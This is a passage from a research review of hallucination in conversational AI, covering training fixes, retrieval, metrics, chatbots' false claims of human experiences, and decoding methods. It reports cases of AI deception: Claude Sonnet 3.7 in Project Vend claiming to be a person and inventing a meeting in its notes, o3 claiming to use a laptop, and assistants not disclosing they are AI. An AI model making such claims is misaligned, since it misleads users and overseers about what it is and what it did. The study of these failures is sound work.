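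Unsupported content therefore seems unnecessary for engaging talk, at least for single replies in conversations about facts. Whether it helps is still unknown. To find out, people would have to hold whole conversations with both kinds of partner and rate them all, as Dinan and colleagues had people do for the original models. A partner that admits ignorance in a third of its replies might become tiresome over a whole conversation, which ratings of single replies would not show.

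### Control codes

Rewriting more than 21,000 replies by hand is expensive. Three other methods leave the targets as they are.

Rashkin and colleagues automatically label each training reply in three ways. They use a word list to detect the first person ("I", "my"). They calculate the reply's *lexical precision*, the share of its words that also occur in the Wikipedia sentence, and class it as high, medium or low. A classifier estimates whether the sentence entails the reply. They add the three labels as codes at the front of the model's input. During training the codes describe the reply that follows, and when the model is in use they always set the codes to "no first person", "high precision" and "entailed".

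The method works because it changes what the model has to match. Without codes, training pushes $q(y)$, the model's probability for reply $y$, towards that reply's share of all the targets. With a code $c$, it pushes $q(y \mid c)$ towards the reply's share of the targets that carry the same code:

$$L = -\sum_c p(c) \sum_y p(y \mid c)\,\ln q(y \mid c).$$

In the tennis example, 40% of the targets would carry the code "entailed", and all of these are the same faithful sentence. A model that matches the data perfectly would give that sentence a probability of 100% when the code is "entailed", and each of the six other replies a probability of one-sixth under the other code. The lowest possible loss falls from 1.75 to 1.08 nats because the code reveals part of the answer in advance. Given the code "entailed", the model can be faithful while still matching its data.

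Human raters scored T5's faithfulness at 3.66 out of 5 without codes and 4.64 with them, and objectivity rose from 2.82 to 4.53. A second method, which resamples a reply up to ten times until it passes the same three checks, raised faithfulness only to 4.14 when used alone.

The drawback is that the controlled model tends to copy, and the share of words taken from the Wikipedia sentence rose from 64% to 84%. When one speaker admires another's unicycling and mentions having no sense of balance, the controlled model responds that unicycles "have also been used in activities similar to mountain biking or trials". Asked when a perfumer created Chanel No. 5, ordinary T5 gives the 1920s, while the controlled model reproduces a whole sentence about flappers and the liberated spirit of the decade.

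Rashkin and colleagues also tried the simplest alternative, discarding every reply that fails the checks. That left about 12,000 of some 74,000 replies, yet T5 trained on these alone did about as well on the automatic measures as T5 trained with the codes. The codes therefore seem to work mainly by picking out the most faithful sixth of the data. Unlike filtering, they let a developer get the chattier style back later by changing the settings.

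### Loss truncation

Loss truncation is Kang and Hashimoto's method of ignoring the targets with the highest loss. It starts with ordinary training on all the data, because the losses mean little at first and the model can learn fluent English even from bad targets. It then continually estimates a cut-off from the last 10,000 examples and skips any target whose loss is above it. In their main experiment on headlines, they skipped 60% of the data.

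This alone raised the headlines' quality score from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered their diversity score from 0.98 to 0.88. Matching human headlines for factual accuracy required a further step, in which the program generates many headlines and keeps one from the most likely tenth. That step raised quality to 0.92 but lowered diversity to 0.12.

The FaithDial study tested truncation and control codes on dialogue, using the same model and raters throughout. The last column shows how much the replies rephrase the source.

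| T5 trained on | Unsupported | Cooperativeness | Engagingness | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dialogues | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 | 1.95 |
| Original, with control codes | 44.2% | 1.97 | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Original, with loss truncation | 42.5% | 2.87 | 1.83 | 1.87 |
| FaithDial | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 | 2.43 |
| FaithDial, with control codes | 20.8% | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.42 |
| FaithDial, with loss truncation | 24.2% | 3.59 | 2.03 | 2.42 |

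On the original dialogues, each method reduced unsupported content by 12 or 13 points, while editing the targets reduced it by 33. Control codes lowered cooperativeness by a full point. Loss truncation barely lowered these ratings, but Kang and Hashimoto found that it reduces diversity, which none of the ratings measures.

Truncation probably falls short here because unsupported replies are too common in conversation to be outliers, so it fails to remove many of them. When asked about being a paramedic, the model trained with truncation still replied, "I'm a nurse and I know a lot about EMS" (emergency medical services).

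### Retrieval

The third method gives the model more source text. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) worked with models that receive only the conversation, without a preselected Wikipedia sentence. Their system turns the conversation and every Wikipedia passage into lists of numbers, picks the passages whose numbers best match the conversation's, and gives them to the model along with the conversation.

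Researchers judged 100 replies per model on topics absent from the training data. Without retrieval, BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, made a factual error in 68.2% of its replies. With retrieval, the rate was between 7.9% and 21.5%, depending on the method. The judges were from the same lab and saw the retrieved passage beside each reply, so they could probably tell which models used retrieval, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

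"Hallucination" in this study means a false statement, so its figures are not comparable with FaithDial's. In one test conversation, about the footballer Thierry Henry, BART without retrieval generated a reply in which Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. Two versions with retrieval gave the correct year, 1977, and both began "I love him too!", which nobody counted as an error. Retrieval can supply the outside facts that people bring to a conversation, but searching Wikipedia cannot support a chatbot's claim to love a footballer.

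In tests by Shuster and colleagues, judges found 85.5% of BART's replies engaging without retrieval and 71.2% to 85.0% with it. The two largest drops are bigger than chance would easily produce, so the paper is a little generous in concluding that factuality does not seem to make conversation worse. The version with the fewest errors made them in 7.9% of its replies and scored 78.0% for engagement, while the most engaging version with retrieval made errors in 21.0% of its replies. When the most accurate system received 25 passages instead of five, its error rate rose to 19.8%.

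### What the automatic metrics measured

Most of these studies also report automatic scores, which are cheaper but less trustworthy than human ratings. Dziri and colleagues used the human labels in BEGIN to test eight metrics. Three count shared words, three compare meanings numerically, one generates questions and checks whether the reply and the source give the same answers, and one uses classifiers trained to detect entailment.

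All eight metrics relied heavily on word overlap. On average, unsupported replies that copied long stretches of the source scored higher than supported replies that paraphrased it. The metrics also did worse with longer sources, such as those in CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, where supported and unsupported replies had nearly identical scores. The best classifier reached an F1 score of 46% (F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms).

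Word overlap with the source can make a wrong answer look faithful. In an example from one of Rashkin and colleagues' controlled models, the source credits Michael Boehm with the concept for the George Foreman grill, and the user asks whether Foreman invented it. The model names Boehm but wrongly answers yes, and nearly every content word in its answer comes from the source.

This makes the automatic results for control codes look too good, since the codes reward copying and use some of the same measures as the evaluation. Rashkin and colleagues recognised this and relied more on their human ratings. The same problem makes FaithDial look worse than it is, because its workers had to paraphrase. After training on the edited replies, T5's word overlap with the source fell slightly, from 61.7 to 59.2, although people found the new replies far more faithful.

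FaithDial's own detector errs in the other direction. Dziri and colleagues trained a classifier on unsupported wizard replies as bad examples and faithful replies, many of them edited, as good examples. T5's unsupported rate fell from 46.5% to 4.3% after the change of data according to the classifier, and from 55.8% to 23.2% according to human raters. A classifier trained this way may partly learn to recognise the style of the edits, and would then favour any model that writes in that style. The human ratings, despite their gaps, are the better guide to how much each repair achieved.

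### Dialogue studies since 2024

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DiaHalu*, tested the FaithDial detector on conversations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 held with themselves. On conversations about factual topics, its F1 score was 42.4, against 42.3 for random guessing. The comparison is loose because the detector probably judged units smaller than whole conversations. Its published precision and recall would imply about 515 flagged conversations, but there were only 371. As a detector, GPT-4 was also unreliable on chit-chat, where it caught only 21% of the faulty conversations.

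Detectors have improved on other kinds of text. *FaithLens* (2025) reports an average score of 86.4 across 12 datasets, but these contain text such as summaries, answers to questions and claims to verify, where opinions and anecdotes are rare.

Chen and colleagues also found hallucinations in 46% of conversations about factual topics and 38% of chit-chat. They counted falsehoods, contradictions, irrelevance and misplaced trust in what the other speaker had said. They would not have counted an invented preference that contradicted nothing, so the larger models' problems were not simply the same disclosures seen earlier.

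Retrieval does not fully fix hallucination either. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and coding, continued each conversation over several turns, and required citations for factual claims. A program then fetched the cited documents and checked whether they supported the claims. The best configuration they tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Even when the right document is available, a model's reply may not agree with it, and early errors in a conversation can lead to later ones.

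Researchers still study the tension between faithfulness and lively conversation. In *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025), five annotators compared replies from a new method with those from rival methods on naturalness, engagingness and faithfulness. Rating all three is better than rating engagement only after removing the unfaithful replies.

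Researchers still use FaithDial as a test, but with a more lenient standard. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) describes a judge based on Anthropic's Claude that accepts facts from the supplied passage or from earlier in the conversation. It also accepts "pure conversational filler with no factual content", but rejects new facts and invented details. This removes some of the audit's harshest verdicts, such as failing a reply for repeating what the other speaker had just said. "I absolutely love to surf" could still either pass as filler or fail as an invented detail about the speaker.

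## Chatbots that claim human experiences

The crowdworker who wrote "I absolutely love to surf" may well have been telling the truth. The sentence becomes false when a chatbot repeats it, because "I" refers to whoever is speaking and a chatbot cannot surf. Maximum-likelihood training teaches a model to reproduce such sentences regardless of who wrote them. Fact-checking the training data would not catch this problem, because every sentence could be true of its writer. A model that matched a set of perfectly honest conversations would still claim to have had a childhood as often as people mention theirs.

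In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) estimated how much of the text used to train chatbots contains claims of human experiences, such as "that movie made me cry".

### What people would accept from a machine

Gros and colleagues took about 100 two-turn excerpts from each of nine sources and presented the second turn as the words of a machine called "R". Some survey participants pictured R as a futuristic humanoid robot, others as a chatbot on a smartphone or smart speaker in 2027. All of them rated from 1 to 5 whether R could truthfully give the reply and how comfortable they would be with it, then did the same for a human speaker. A reply counted as possible for the machine if its mean and median ratings were both at least 3. More than half of the survey responses failed quality checks, which left 880 excerpts with about four ratings each per type of machine.

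| Source | What it contains | Impossible for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | Restaurant bookings and similar tasks | Almost none |
| Persuasion for Good | Attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity | About 10% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | Replies to someone describing their feelings | About 10% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Chat based on Wikipedia passages | About 14% |
| Reddit | Posts from 100 busy forums | About 20% |
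| Multi-Session Chat | Strangers getting acquainted while playing assigned characters | About 30% |
| Blender | A chatbot's replies to people | About a third |
| Blender 2 | A newer chatbot's replies to "are you a robot?" and similar questions | About a third |
| PersonaChat | Single sentences from invented character descriptions | About half |

Sympathetic replies mostly passed, presumably because a listener can ask about someone's feelings without claiming to have any. But even at a 10% rate of impossible claims, a conversation with ten replies would contain at least one such claim about 65% of the time if the replies were independent.

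Blender's developers trained it on a mixture resembling four of the human sources: Reddit, Multi-Session Chat, Wizard of Wikipedia and Empathetic Dialogues. A model that copied any mix of these would produce impossible replies at most 30% of the time. Blender's rate is slightly higher, but with only 100 excerpts the difference could easily be due to chance. The human data are enough to account for most of Blender's impossible replies.

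Some of the participants' ratings are hard to dispute. All four raters gave the lowest score for a chatbot to a reply in which Blender mentions an older sister who is its best friend. Other ratings depend on whether a machine can have feelings or preferences, which is contested. Gros and colleagues sorted 215 written explanations from participants who had given at least one low or middling rating. Many were too vague to use, but the most common clear objection, made in 25 of them, was that a machine can't have feelings or preferences. Anyone who thinks a program could prefer one film to another would call fewer of the rated replies false. In Wizard of Wikipedia, roughly a third of replies went beyond the source through personal disclosure, but raters rejected only about 14%, so they seem to have accepted much of this disclosure from a machine.

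Participants considered about half of the PersonaChat sentences impossible for a machine, but were uncomfortable with only about 30%. Giving the machine a humanoid body raised the mean rating for possibility slightly, from 3.48 to 3.62.

Gros and colleagues then trained classifiers to block a chatbot's impossible replies. One of the best caught 84% of the impossible replies in the test data, but 59% of the replies it flagged were acceptable to the raters. Its accuracy was 74%, lower than the 81% it would have scored by letting every reply through. Raters disagreed so much that even a perfect classifier would have scored only 87%. Gros and colleagues considered these results too weak for a real product.

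Gros and colleagues also tested a prompt that introduced the speaker as an AI assistant, using 40 human turns that had previously drawn low-rated replies. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, still gave impossible replies 17% of the time (margin of error 8% to 25%). Models with about 1 billion parameters did no worse. OpenAI's models did better than GPT-Neo models of similar size, which the researchers tentatively attributed to OpenAI's additional training in following instructions.

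### A biography in the source

The worst-rated source, PersonaChat, was created to give chatbots a consistent personality, which they lacked when they learned from thousands of speakers. For *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) asked crowdworkers to invent 1,155 characters, each described in at least five short sentences. Pairs of other workers then played randomly chosen characters in 10,907 conversations, with instructions to chat naturally and get to know each other. A model trained on these conversations can receive a character's description as part of its input.

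One character likes to ski, hates Mexican food and has an unhappy marriage. If a model given this description writes "I like to ski", the output is faithful to the source, which contains that exact sentence, but false of the program. Similarly, a model may answer "Mars" to a question about a document that says the Olympics were held there. The person asking that question knows about the document, but someone talking to the chatbot can't see the character description.

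The skiing claim was probably not true of the worker who typed it either. Zhang and colleagues told workers not to put real personal information in the descriptions, and the workers who later used them were playing the characters described, so PersonaChat is a collection of role-play. A model trained on it learns to speak as the characters do, but its users have not agreed to role-play.

A biography also leaves many details for the speaker to invent. In the skier's conversation, the other character has four children, and the worker playing that character adds that they are between 10 and 21. The skier replies, "I do not have children at the moment." Neither detail is in the descriptions, so both are extrinsic additions.

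Zhang and colleagues tested the models by having crowdworkers chat with them without telling the workers that their partner was a program. Each worker then saw two descriptions and guessed which one belonged to the partner. For the strongest type of model, workers guessed correctly 59% of the time when the model had no description and 81% when it had one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that descriptions made models more consistent, but the consistency rating rose only from 3.36 to 3.44 out of 5, which is small enough to be chance. The engagingness rating for the same type of model fell from 3.88 to 3.50.

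The workers did not know they were talking to a program, so they did not penalize a model for claiming to own a dog. Gros and colleagues recommend asking raters whether a reply is good *for an AI chatbot* and telling crowdworkers who supply example replies that they are playing a machine.

Training a chatbot to be consistent does not stop it from claiming human experiences. The better it keeps to a human character, the more false things it says about itself. In *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a chatbot with the character line "i have a big pet dog" introduces itself as Edubot and says it is "just walking my dog". The person then asks how old the dog is and whether it has had its vaccinations.

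### Role-play and self-description

If a user asks a chatbot to play a retired ski instructor, "I skied for forty years" is part of the requested role and belongs to the character, like a line in a play. The same sentence is a false statement about the chatbot if the user sincerely asks what it does at weekends. Because the wording is identical, the distinction depends on whether the user has asked for the pretence or at least knows about it.

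By this test, a developer's instruction to play a character is not enough. Gros and colleagues mention an earlier chatbot that pretended to be Mount Everest, which could hardly have misled anyone, but a character who has a dog and likes Italian food could mislead people.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar limit in a code of conduct for chatbots. The code prohibits "fabricated personal information" by default, including claims to have a body, a home, relationships, hobbies or lived experiences. An informed adult can override this, for example by explicitly requesting role-play.

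Many requests are less explicit. A user might ask "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", which implies that the chatbot had a childhood, without saying that they want fiction. An answer that describes a childhood would be a false self-description under the code, even if the user enjoyed it.

Role-play also has its own standard of accuracy. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) asked a language model to write a diary entry as a fictional AI. About half of the entries described an AI's day, and the rest described a human's. The model was free to invent a day, but it had to be an AI's day, so the entries about a human's day failed as role-play, though they were not lies.

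### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Current assistants get much more training in how to present themselves than Blender did, but they still make such claims. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) tested four assistants, all since superseded: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Another copy of Gemini played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each assistant. Three models then checked every reply for human-like behaviour, such as claims to have a personal history or a body.

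Empathy, agreement and other friendly behaviour were the most common. In GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which the researchers tested with several simulated users, claims to have a body were the rarest of four broad categories. These claims could be casual. When one simulated user asks how the assistant copes with uncomfortable situations, it recommends deep breaths, arriving early and stepping outside for a few minutes, and says it has found all three helpful. The advice is sensible, but the assistant's claim to have used it is false.

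For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the opening reply, so single-question tests would miss many of them. Assistants were also more likely to make a human-like claim just after making another. This could reflect exposure bias, in which a model builds on its own earlier errors, but a user who keeps asking about childhood would produce the same pattern, and the study does not separate the two explanations.

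In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. On March 31 it described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, though no such person worked there. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

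No one had asked the model to claim to be a person. Its instructions stated that it was "a digital agent", so the claims were intrinsic hallucinations, because they contradicted the source. But the instructions also called it the owner of a vending machine and gave it an email address and a "home office". These details might have contributed, since in ordinary text they nearly always belong to a person. When employees objected, the model sent emails expressing alarm to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes later described a meeting that had not taken place, in which security staff explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After that it stopped claiming to be a person. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode.

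Huang and colleagues tested 26 recent models on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations. One of their rules requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI when a user seems to be treating it as a real person. Across all the models, replies broke this rule in 63% of the checks. Even the two models with the fewest violations overall, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, broke it in 53% and 59%.

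These rates would be lower in everyday use, because every test message had already led at least one of three older models to break the rule. Failing to mention being an AI is also less serious than claiming to have a sister. Still, this was among the most common failures and the one that improved least in recent releases. Extended reasoning before replying did not lower violation rates overall. Models that reason for longer can presumably work out that they are programs, so inability is unlikely to explain the violations.

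### How much human text explains

For chatbots trained directly on human conversations, the training data are an established cause of claims to human experiences. The best evidence is that chatbots produced less unsupported content when trained on FaithDial's conversations, which were edited to remove claims such as a love of surfing.

The same explanation is plausible for current assistants but less certain, because later training also shapes how they describe themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that developers' training suppresses mentions of family and childhood while encouraging friendliness, which would explain why four companies' assistants behaved similarly. They did not test this by comparing models before and after that training.

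*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more general account, in which a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of characters because its training text is full of real and fictional people. Later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. A shorter version, Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, lists the blazer claim among the human-like behaviours to be explained. On this account, it is unsurprising that Claude could imitate a human shopkeeper, but the account does not explain why the imitation began that night or ended the next day.

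Besides imitation, training that rewards convincing answers could encourage chatbots to claim human experiences. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, claimed on different occasions to have a laptop and to be making phone calls. A user who believes that a model has checked its answer on a laptop may trust the answer more, so training could reinforce such claims even if they first came from human text. Imitation is the most likely explanation for a claim that wouldn't make an answer more convincing, such as that a task the model finished in seconds took all afternoon, because people often describe their work that way.

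Accurate self-descriptions may have the same origin as false ones. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, the model whose diaries described human days also denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies, usually in stock phrases beginning "As an AI language model". The paper argues that if human diaries explain the diary entries, transcripts of AI assistants explain the denials equally well. A correct denial would then be no evidence that the model can tell which descriptions apply to it.

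## Choosing words at random to avoid dull replies

In the mid-2010s, the usual complaint about chatbots trained on conversations was that they answered almost anything with "I don't know". *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) gives the example of a model trained on 20 million pairs of lines from a collection of subtitles. Its replies include "I don't know.", "I don't know!" and "I don't know, sir."

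Dull replies are common in the training data and resemble one another, while specific replies all differ. Suppose 5% of people answer a question with "I don't know" and the other 95% give fifty different, more interesting answers, at 1.9% each. "I don't know" is then the most likely single reply, so a model that always picks the most likely reply will give it every time.

"I don't know" is also safe, because it makes no claim about the subject. Making replies less dull leads a model to make more claims, which gives it more chances to be wrong.

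### Rewarding specific replies

One remedy, from 2016, changes how the program scores replies. Ordinary decoding looks for a reply $y$ with a high probability given the source $x$. The new objective, *maximum mutual information*, subtracts the reply's general probability, meaning its probability when the model ignores the source:

$$\text{score}(y) = \ln q(y \mid x) - \lambda \ln q(y).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. "I don't know" is likely after any question, so the correction lowers its score a lot. A reply scores well if it is much more likely after this question than in general.

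Suppose someone asks when Thierry Henry, the footballer from the retrieval tests, was born (in 1977). The probabilities below are invented.

| Reply | Probability after this question | General probability | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 5% | 1% | 1.61 |
| "In 1977" | 2% | 0.01% | 5.30 |
| "In 1931" | 1% | 0.004% | 5.52 |

Ordinary scoring ranks "I don't know" first. The new score favors 1931 because that year is rarer in general, even though the model gives the right year twice the probability of 1931 after this question. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the right year would win by 0.69 to 0.46. The formula rewards replies that are specific to the question but doesn't check whether they are correct.

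### Greedy decoding and random sampling

Another remedy leaves the scores unchanged but picks words partly at random. *Greedy decoding* takes the most likely word at every step. *Beam search* is more thorough. It keeps several promising partial texts and returns the one with the highest overall probability.

For long open-ended text, both work badly. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search produced a sentence about a Mexican university, then repeated the university's name over and over. They found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more likely, so the model keeps repeating it.

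Drawing words in exact proportion to their probabilities caused the opposite problem, and the same story turned into nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Holtzman and colleagues blame an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of words that are each very unlikely but together have a fair chance of being chosen. If the tail held 5% of the probability at every step, about 64% of 20-word sentences would contain at least one word from it.

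Most decoding rules therefore allow some randomness but limit it. In this example, a model has to complete "Roald Dahl also wrote", and each title counts as a single word. Two of the titles are by H. G. Wells. The second column gives the model's original probabilities, which are invented for illustration, and the columns after it show how three common rules change them.

| Next title | Unchanged | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
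|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Matilda* | 50% | 61.0% | 54.3% | 78.7% | 31.9% |
| *The BFG* | 20% | 24.4% | 21.7% | 12.6% | 20.2% |
| *The Time Machine* (Wells) | 12% | 14.6% | 13.0% | 4.5% | 15.6% |
| *The Twits* | 10% | 0% | 10.9% | 3.1% | 14.3% |
| *The Invisible Man* (Wells) | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| *Esio Trot* | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| **Chance of an error** | **17%** | **14.6%** | **13.0%** | **5.3%** | **25.7%** |

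Greedy decoding would always give *Matilda*, with no errors and no variety.

*Top-k sampling* keeps the $k$ most likely words and draws from them. *Nucleus sampling*, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the most likely words until their combined probability reaches a threshold $p$. The models in the Wizard of Wikipedia audit used it to generate their replies. Here the first three titles reach only 82%, so a threshold of 90% adds a fourth. *Temperature* keeps every word but raises each probability to the power $1/T$, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature below 1 favours the most likely words, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

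Nucleus sampling has an advantage over top-k because the size of the nucleus changes from step to step. After "I like", hundreds of words may be reasonable, and a small $k$ would discard most of them. After "Henry was born in", only one year is right, and a large $k$ would keep many wrong ones.

No cut-off can keep *The Twits* and exclude *The Time Machine*, because this model ranks the wrong title higher. Holtzman and colleagues preferred nucleus sampling because its output was closest to human text in predictability and variety, but they did not test whether the output was true.

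### Five decoding rules compared on 1,500 replies

In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) used human judges to measure how the decoding rule affects hallucination. They trained GPT-2 on OpenDialKG, a set of conversations about films, books, music and sport. The source includes simple database facts, such as "*Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, written by, Roald Dahl". They took 300 replies from each of five decoding settings, and three crowdworkers compared each reply with the supplied facts.

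| Decoding | Extrinsic only | Intrinsic only | Both | Total hallucinated | Faithful | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 17.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 21.3% | 69.0% | 9.7% |
| Beam search | 18.3% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 25.7% | 68.0% | 6.3% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 25.3% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 31.7% | 64.7% | 3.7% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.5 | 23.3% | 5.3% | 4.3% | 33.0% | 59.9% | 7.0% |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 28.3% | 7.0% | 5.0% | 40.3% | 55.0% | 4.7% |

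Greedy decoding produced the fewest hallucinations and top-k sampling the most. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic under every decoding rule. In one reply, the model correctly agreed that Dahl had written a particular book, then wrongly credited him with *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*.

The model and its training were the same throughout, so the 19-point gap between greedy decoding and top-k is good evidence that choosing words at random can cause hallucination. With 300 replies per rule, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points. The differences between greedy and beam search, and between the two nucleus settings, are small enough to be due to chance.

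Dziri and colleagues also conclude that greater diversity goes with more hallucination. The evidence for this is weaker, because they did not measure diversity and used the share of generic replies as a stand-in. Across the five settings, that share's correlation with hallucination is about −0.7, which chance could easily produce with so few points. The wider nucleus should also give more varied text than the narrower one, but it did not lead to more hallucinations.

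Moving from greedy decoding to top-k sampling reduced generic replies by only 5 points but faithful replies by 14, so most of the extra hallucinations replaced faithful replies. This fits the idea that a fixed list of 20 candidates does the most harm where the model ranks the right word first and every alternative is wrong, as with an author's name.

Even without random word choice, 21% of replies contained hallucinations. The training conversations are a likely reason, since 54.8% of their human replies mention people, titles or other names that neither the conversation nor the nearby facts in the database support. The judges compared replies only with the supplied facts, so some of the details the models added may have been true.

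### Less chance towards the end of a sentence

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* that choosing words at random harms accuracy more late in a sentence than early on. Almost any opening can lead to a true sentence, but after "Samuel Witwer's father is", few continuations are true. Their model made up "a Lutheran minister".

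Their method, *factual-nucleus sampling*, shrinks the nucleus as the sentence goes on. For word $t$ of a sentence, the threshold is

$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p \times \lambda^{t-1}\}.$$

Here $p$ is the starting threshold, $\lambda$ (unrelated to the earlier $\lambda$) sets how fast it shrinks, and $\omega$ is its floor. With $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the threshold is 0.9 for the first word, 0.59 for the fifth, and 0.3 from the twelfth on. It returns to 0.9 at the start of the next sentence.

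To test this, Lee and colleagues had models continue thousands of short prompts, ten times each. A program searched the relevant Wikipedia article for each person, place or other named thing in the continuations and counted missing names as errors. The researchers measured variety as the number of different four-word sequences in the ten continuations, relative to their length. These are the results for prompts that stated a fact.

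| Model and decoding | Names not in the article | Variety | Ends in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Same, nucleus 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Same, factual nucleus with floor 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Same, factual nucleus with floor 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Same, extra training, nucleus 0.9 | 31.6% | 0.81 | 1.4% |
| 530 billion parameters, nucleus 0.9 | 33.3% | 0.90 | 0.1% |

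With the lower floor, factual-nucleus sampling removed most of the extra errors that ordinary nucleus sampling caused, but also over a third of the variety. The higher floor removed about half of the extra errors and left variety at 0.78, close to the 0.77 that Lee and colleagues measured in Wikipedia articles. When they instead lowered the ordinary nucleus threshold, they got more errors than with factual-nucleus sampling at any given level of variety. Errors therefore depend on where the randomness falls in a sentence as well as how much of it there is.

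The comparison with greedy decoding is less informative. Greedy decoding gives the same text all ten times, so its variety could never exceed about 0.1. The error measure probably overstates the harm from sampling, because a continuation that changes subject may contain correct names that the article doesn't mention. The measure correlated strongly with the factuality judgments of one of the researchers, who checked 200 continuations by hand (−0.77), but less strongly with a majority vote that included two crowdworkers (−0.46).

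The extra training in the fifth row used Wikipedia text with two changes. Lee and colleagues put the article's title before every sentence, to make clear whom "he" or "she" referred to, and trained the model only on the second half of each sentence. With the same ordinary nucleus sampling, errors fell by 21 points while variety fell only from 0.88 to 0.81. Training on unaltered Wikipedia text had almost no effect.

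### How much variety current models offer

Random sampling often produces little variety in today's assistants. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly gives Valparaíso, Chile, when asked for a random city. The answer is repetitive but not false, since Valparaíso is a real city.

Their study of 14 models examined why raising the temperature doesn't fix this. It measured validity, meaning whether an output is an acceptable answer, which in a story has little to do with truth. They found two faults in the models' probabilities. Valid and invalid words are mixed together in the ranking, like the titles by Dahl and Wells. Probability is also too concentrated on a few valid words, with the rest spread over many invalid ones. A higher temperature moves probability away from the most likely words, but much of it goes to invalid ones.

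One of their tasks, naming a random US state, comes closer to testing fabrication, because an answer that names no state is wrong. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, all the usual cut-offs reduced either variety or validity. Banayeeanzade and colleagues then set the cut-off to the number of valid next words, without specifying which words were valid. This gave full variety with no invalid answers, because the model had ranked all the valid words first. The conflict between variety and validity in this task therefore came from the decoding rules, which did not cut the list where the valid words ended. The same method did not remove the conflict in a random-number task, and in story writing the model's ranking badly mixed valid and invalid words.

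In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied variety on a larger scale. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, using nucleus sampling at 0.9 and a temperature of 1. A program scored how similar each pair of answers was in meaning, with 1 for identical. In 79% of cases, the answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the model Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

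Raising the temperature to 2 did little to make replies more varied. The test also used *min-p sampling*, which discards any word whose probability is below a set fraction of the top word's, and 61.2% of reply pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* that these scores lack a proper comparison. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a style, so they score fairly high even if their ideas differ. Using answers from 43 of the original models, the researchers found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Nobody had measured how similar human answers would be, either.

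The effect is smaller after allowing for the objection, but it remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. This may partly be an accurate reflection of human habit, because people have made the comparison since antiquity. The most effective rewordings of the request also cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and the researchers did not test quality.

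Neither study measures fabrication, because a metaphor about time can't be false in the way a birth date can. But they do show that choosing words at random doesn't guarantee varied ideas, since a model can phrase the same river metaphor in fifty ways.

### Asking for several answers at once

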